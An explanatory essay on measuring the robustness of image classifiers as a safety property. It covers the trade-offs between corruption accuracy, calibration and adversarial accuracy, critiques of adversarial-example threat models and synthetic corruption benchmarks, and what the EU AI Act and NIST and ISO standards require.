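A robustness score measures how often a classifier makes mistakes on altered images. Whether a higher score means a safer classifier depends on how much harm those mistakes do, who causes them and whether anyone notices them in time.

### Why robustness counts as a safety problem

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides the field into four problems. Robustness means withstanding hazards, and monitoring means detecting them. Alignment means building models that pursue human values, and systemic safety includes using machine learning to defend against cyberattacks.

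They give two reasons for working on robustness. One is that rare events can do great harm. A self-driving car should recognize a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden, but ignore one that is printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Models trained on petabytes of driving data still struggle with such cases, and a single mistake can cause a crash. The other reason is that attackers look for weaknesses. A malware detector is of little use if criminals can easily disguise their programs.

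Corruption accuracy covers only part of the first concern. It averages a model's accuracy over familiar kinds of image damage, so a model could gain several points and still misread every upside-down sign.

Even robust classifiers make many mistakes, so operators also need to know when to distrust an answer. Calibration measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model is 70% confident in each of 100 answers, about 70 should be right. Anomaly detection measures whether a model can recognise an image that fits none of its categories, such as a shoe sent to a bird classifier.

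Suppose one classifier gets 80 of 100 foggy images right, but its confidence is unrelated to whether an answer is right. Another gets only 75 right, but 20 of its 25 mistakes are among its 25 least confident answers. If a person checks the 25 least confident answers from each and corrects the mistakes, the first has about 15 mistakes left and the second has 5.

A change in training can improve one of these measures and worsen another. The table shows CIFAR-10 results from Hendrycks and colleagues' PixMix experiments. Outlier Exposure trains a network to be uncertain about a large set of unrelated images. The last column gives the chance that the detector ranks a random anomaly as more unusual than a random ordinary image, so guessing would score 50%.

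| Training | Corruption accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Anomaly detection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.6 | 22.7 | 91.9 |
| Mixup | 79.0 | 12.1 | 88.2 |
| AugMix | 87.6 | 9.4 | 89.2 |
| Outlier Exposure | 74.9 | 13.0 | 98.4 |
| PixMix | 90.5 | 3.7 | 97.0 |

AugMix more than halved the errors on corrupted images but made anomaly detection slightly worse. Outlier Exposure improved anomaly detection the most but barely improved accuracy on corrupted images. PixMix improved both, so the two goals don't have to conflict. Adaptation can change safety scores even more. When Trivedi and colleagues added CutMix to the fine-tuning stage of LP+FT in their 2022 experiments, calibration error fell from 22% to 15%, but anomaly detection fell from 65% to 27%, which is worse than guessing.

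### Does a higher score only mean a more capable model?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, argue that many safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. A developer can score higher on such a benchmark by training a larger model and present the result as progress in safety. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) had already asked researchers to explain how their work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities.

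Ren and colleagues rank models on a safety measure and on capability, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings. For image classifiers, they measure capability by ImageNet accuracy. They treat a correlation below 40% as low.

| Safety measure | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Calibration, Brier score | 98.5 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-A | 97.9 |
| Calibration, root-mean-square error | 15.2 |
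| Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 | −41.8 |

The two calibration results show how much the choice of formula matters. In its simplest form, the Brier score is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24, while one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09, which is better. Both are perfectly calibrated, with a root-mean-square calibration error of zero, so the whole difference in Brier score comes from accuracy.

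*Safetywashing* does not report a correlation for ImageNet-C, and its ImageNet-A result can't be used instead, because ImageNet-A contains difficult natural photographs rather than degraded ones. Ren and colleagues say that early research on corruptions controlled for capability, as relative corruption error does, and complain that later work moved away from such measures.

More accurate models usually do better on corrupted images, so higher corruption accuracy may reflect only general capability. But general capability can't explain every difference. Hwang and colleagues' three ImageNet classifiers differed widely on ImageNet-C despite almost equal clean accuracy, and AugMix greatly improved corruption accuracy on CIFAR-10 while barely changing clean accuracy.

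The objection doesn't seem to apply to adversarial accuracy, but the −41.8% correlation is weak evidence for that. It comes only from models on a list of adversarially trained networks, and about four fifths of the list consists of four ResNet designs trained with different attack budgets. A larger budget generally lowers clean accuracy and raises adversarial accuracy, so the negative correlation may mostly reflect the choice of budget. Ordinary models are a better test. CLIP is highly capable, but its adversarial accuracy was zero without adversarial fine-tuning, so greater capability alone doesn't bring this kind of robustness.

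A measure can be independent of capability and still have little to do with safety, and Ren and colleagues accept that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. A property can also matter for safety even if it correlates strongly with capability. A car that recognises more pedestrians in fog is safer even if the improvement came from a larger model. An engineer choosing between two classifiers should therefore look at raw corruption accuracy. The comparison with clean accuracy matters when someone claims that a new method made models more robust.

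### A choice between two classifiers

Suppose model A has a clean accuracy of 95% and an adversarial accuracy of 20%, while model B has 85% and 50%. If an attacker alters a share q of the inputs, their average accuracies are

$$A:\;95-75q\qquad B:\;85-35q$$

The two averages are equal when 40q = 10, so B's is higher only if the attacker alters more than 25% of the inputs.

A compromise between A and B may never be the best choice. A model C with 88% clean and 30% adversarial accuracy beats B on clean images and A on attacked ones, but for every value of q, either A or B has higher average accuracy. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) shows the same pattern in three real models. One robust model overtakes the undefended one when attacks make up at least 7.1% of inputs, and the model between them is never the best.

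The 25% threshold assumes that all mistakes cost the same. If a mistake on an attacked image costs k times as much as an ordinary one, B has the lower expected cost when

$$\frac{q}{1-q}>\frac{1}{3k}$$

With k = 100, the threshold falls from 25% to about 0.3%. A wrong answer that lets a stranger into a building should count for more than one about a holiday photo.

The average is also misleading when the attacker can choose which images to send. For example, an attacker may need to get only one banned picture past a filter. If each attempt succeeds independently at the measured rate, the probability that at least one of five altered pictures will get through is 99.97% for A and 97% for B. B therefore offers almost no extra protection, even though its adversarial accuracy is 30 points higher.

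B is easier to defeat with unaltered pictures. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary examples until the model gets one wrong. An attacker who made twenty attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once against A and a 96% chance against B. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defence that lowers clean accuracy should count as making a system less secure unless its designers can show otherwise.

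Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, takes a different view in it. He argues that attackers care about whether they can find errors easily, repeat them and use them against other models, none of which a standard test set measures. He recommends approximating real conditions of use, because assuming attackers are never present is usually too optimistic and assuming they are always present is too pessimistic.

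The average is the right measure when the inputs don't depend on the model's weaknesses, the mistakes are about equally serious and the engineer can estimate how often each condition occurs. Fog meets the first requirement because it appears regardless of which photographs are hardest for the classifier. An attack can meet it too, for instance if malicious software in a camera alters whatever the camera records.

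### Do real attackers make tiny changes?

Most research on adversarial accuracy assumes the attacker is given a random image and can change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers face these limits and could not find a compelling one. People who illegally stream boxing matches will crop or re-film the picture to evade copyright filters, and their viewers don't mind. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, which takes less skill than designing a subtle pattern and works every time.

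They also tested a defended MNIST classifier from Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many attacks within its perturbation budget. When they changed only the background and left the digit clearly readable, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. In another attack, they drew lines across the digits at random angles. This needed no knowledge of the model, and the median number of attempts before an error was six.

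Some replies come from people who share these concerns. Goodfellow and colleagues intended small perturbations as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped the solutions would carry over to other attacks. Gilmer and colleagues report that the solutions haven't, but Goodfellow still considers the work useful basic research. Hendrycks and Carlini's group agree that simplified problems help progress, and ask for more tests with visible changes, attacks the defender doesn't know in advance, and attackers who can only query the model.

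Tests with small budgets can also reveal vulnerability to less restricted attackers. An attacker who may make any change that leaves a bird recognisable can also make changes within 4/255, so with the same knowledge and computing power, that attacker will do at least as well as one limited to 4/255. Low adversarial accuracy at 4/255 is therefore evidence that a classifier is vulnerable to both attackers, but high accuracy is evidence of robustness only against the limited one.

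A separate problem is that PGD needs the model's gradients, which a real attacker may not have. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues worked with industry and could not identify a real attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar point about network intrusion and says that simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical.

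These two papers are about network traffic, where an attacker can't change one feature without affecting others. Pixels are easier to change, and attacks built on a public pretrained model can also fool classifiers adapted from it, especially those adapted with LoRA. The assumption that attackers have gradients is therefore more plausible for a classifier built on a public model than for one whose owner keeps every version private.

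### What synthetic corruptions leave out

Corruption benchmarks have a similar problem, because they use software to imitate real damage. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compares synthetic and real damage for semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of a street scene. It tests models trained on clear scenes on the 15 standard corruptions at severity 3, and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. A correlation of 1 between the two sets of scores would mean that the synthetic scores predict the real ones perfectly.

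| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models overall. That seems too strong, since with a correlation of 0.759, the synthetic average accounts for only about 58% of the variation in the real scores. The correlation also doesn't show whether the accuracies themselves match. The fog result is a clear reason for caution, because synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. The night result is less surprising, since ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes images lighter.

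ImageNet-C also corrupts finished photographs, while many real faults begin in the camera. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, 202,000 images made by photographing 2,000 Tiny-ImageNet pictures with the lights on or off and varying sensitivity (ISO), shutter speed and aperture. Existing digital augmentations don't reproduce these changes. A later version, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, uses printed pictures and six kinds of lighting, according to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025).

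Both datasets use three values each for shutter speed, ISO and aperture, which gives 27 combinations. The shutter speeds run from 1/4 to 1/1000 of a second, a 250-fold difference in light. The ISO values differ by a factor of 64, and the apertures change the light by a factor of about 10, so the brightest combination is about 160,000 times brighter than the darkest. No sensor can record that whole range, so some images lose detail that later processing can't restore. The settings also interact. A photographer who shortens the exposure to avoid motion blur may have to raise the ISO, which adds noise, but ImageNet-C applies blur and noise separately.

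Camera faults can also persist from one image to the next. A stuck pixel stays in the same place in every photograph, whereas ImageNet-C generates new impulse noise for each image. Mistakes can build up in systems that carry information between images, and *Failure or Drift?* (2026) points this out for software that maps a moving camera's surroundings. Test-time adaptation also carries information forward, so a benchmark that resets the model after every corruption could miss this kind of failure.

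The benchmarks also don't show how common each fault is. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) found that researchers often don't know or examine the true likelihood of the corruptions they use. Mean corruption accuracy gives frosted-glass blur the same weight as fog, even if a roadside camera is exposed to fog every week and never to frosted glass. An engineer with records from the camera could weight the scores by how often each condition occurs.

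### What laws and standards ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements only for high-risk systems, such as some of those used in biometrics, hiring and medical devices. A bird app would normally fall outside it. These high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of all three and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those arising from their surroundings, which would cover many corruptions. The cybersecurity provisions mention adversarial examples by name, along with poisoned training data and poisoned pretrained components.

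The Act doesn't set a minimum score for accuracy or robustness. Under Article 9, providers must test each system against metrics and thresholds that they define beforehand and that suit its purpose. Whether model B's 50% adversarial accuracy is acceptable would therefore depend on how the model is used and on what the provider could justify.

These duties don't apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU postponed their start from 2 August 2026 in Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay should give companies access to technical standards and guidelines before the rules take effect.

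*Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge and by the stage of learning they target. Adversarial accuracy measures only resistance to what NIST calls evasion, in which the attacker alters the input to a trained model. A good AutoAttack score therefore doesn't rule out a poisoning attack, such as a backdoor hidden in a public pretrained model. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance and sets no pass mark.

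The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) is an overview of methods, and Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, which try to prove that no change within a stated range can alter a network's answer. PGD and AutoAttack can't provide such a proof. Engineers can use the series to choose and carry out an assessment, but it doesn't set a minimum accuracy for all classifiers. Like NIST's taxonomy, it doesn't by itself require anyone to retest a model after adaptation.

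The AI Act comes closer to requiring a new test. After a substantial modification, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the first assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Fine-tuning could qualify, but the Act doesn't require new robustness tests for every fine-tuned model. A deployer that substantially modifies someone else's system for a high-risk use also takes on the duties of a provider, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026).

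Test-time adaptation may not trigger a new assessment, because if a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A model could then update itself on every batch, although Article 15 would still require it to perform consistently.
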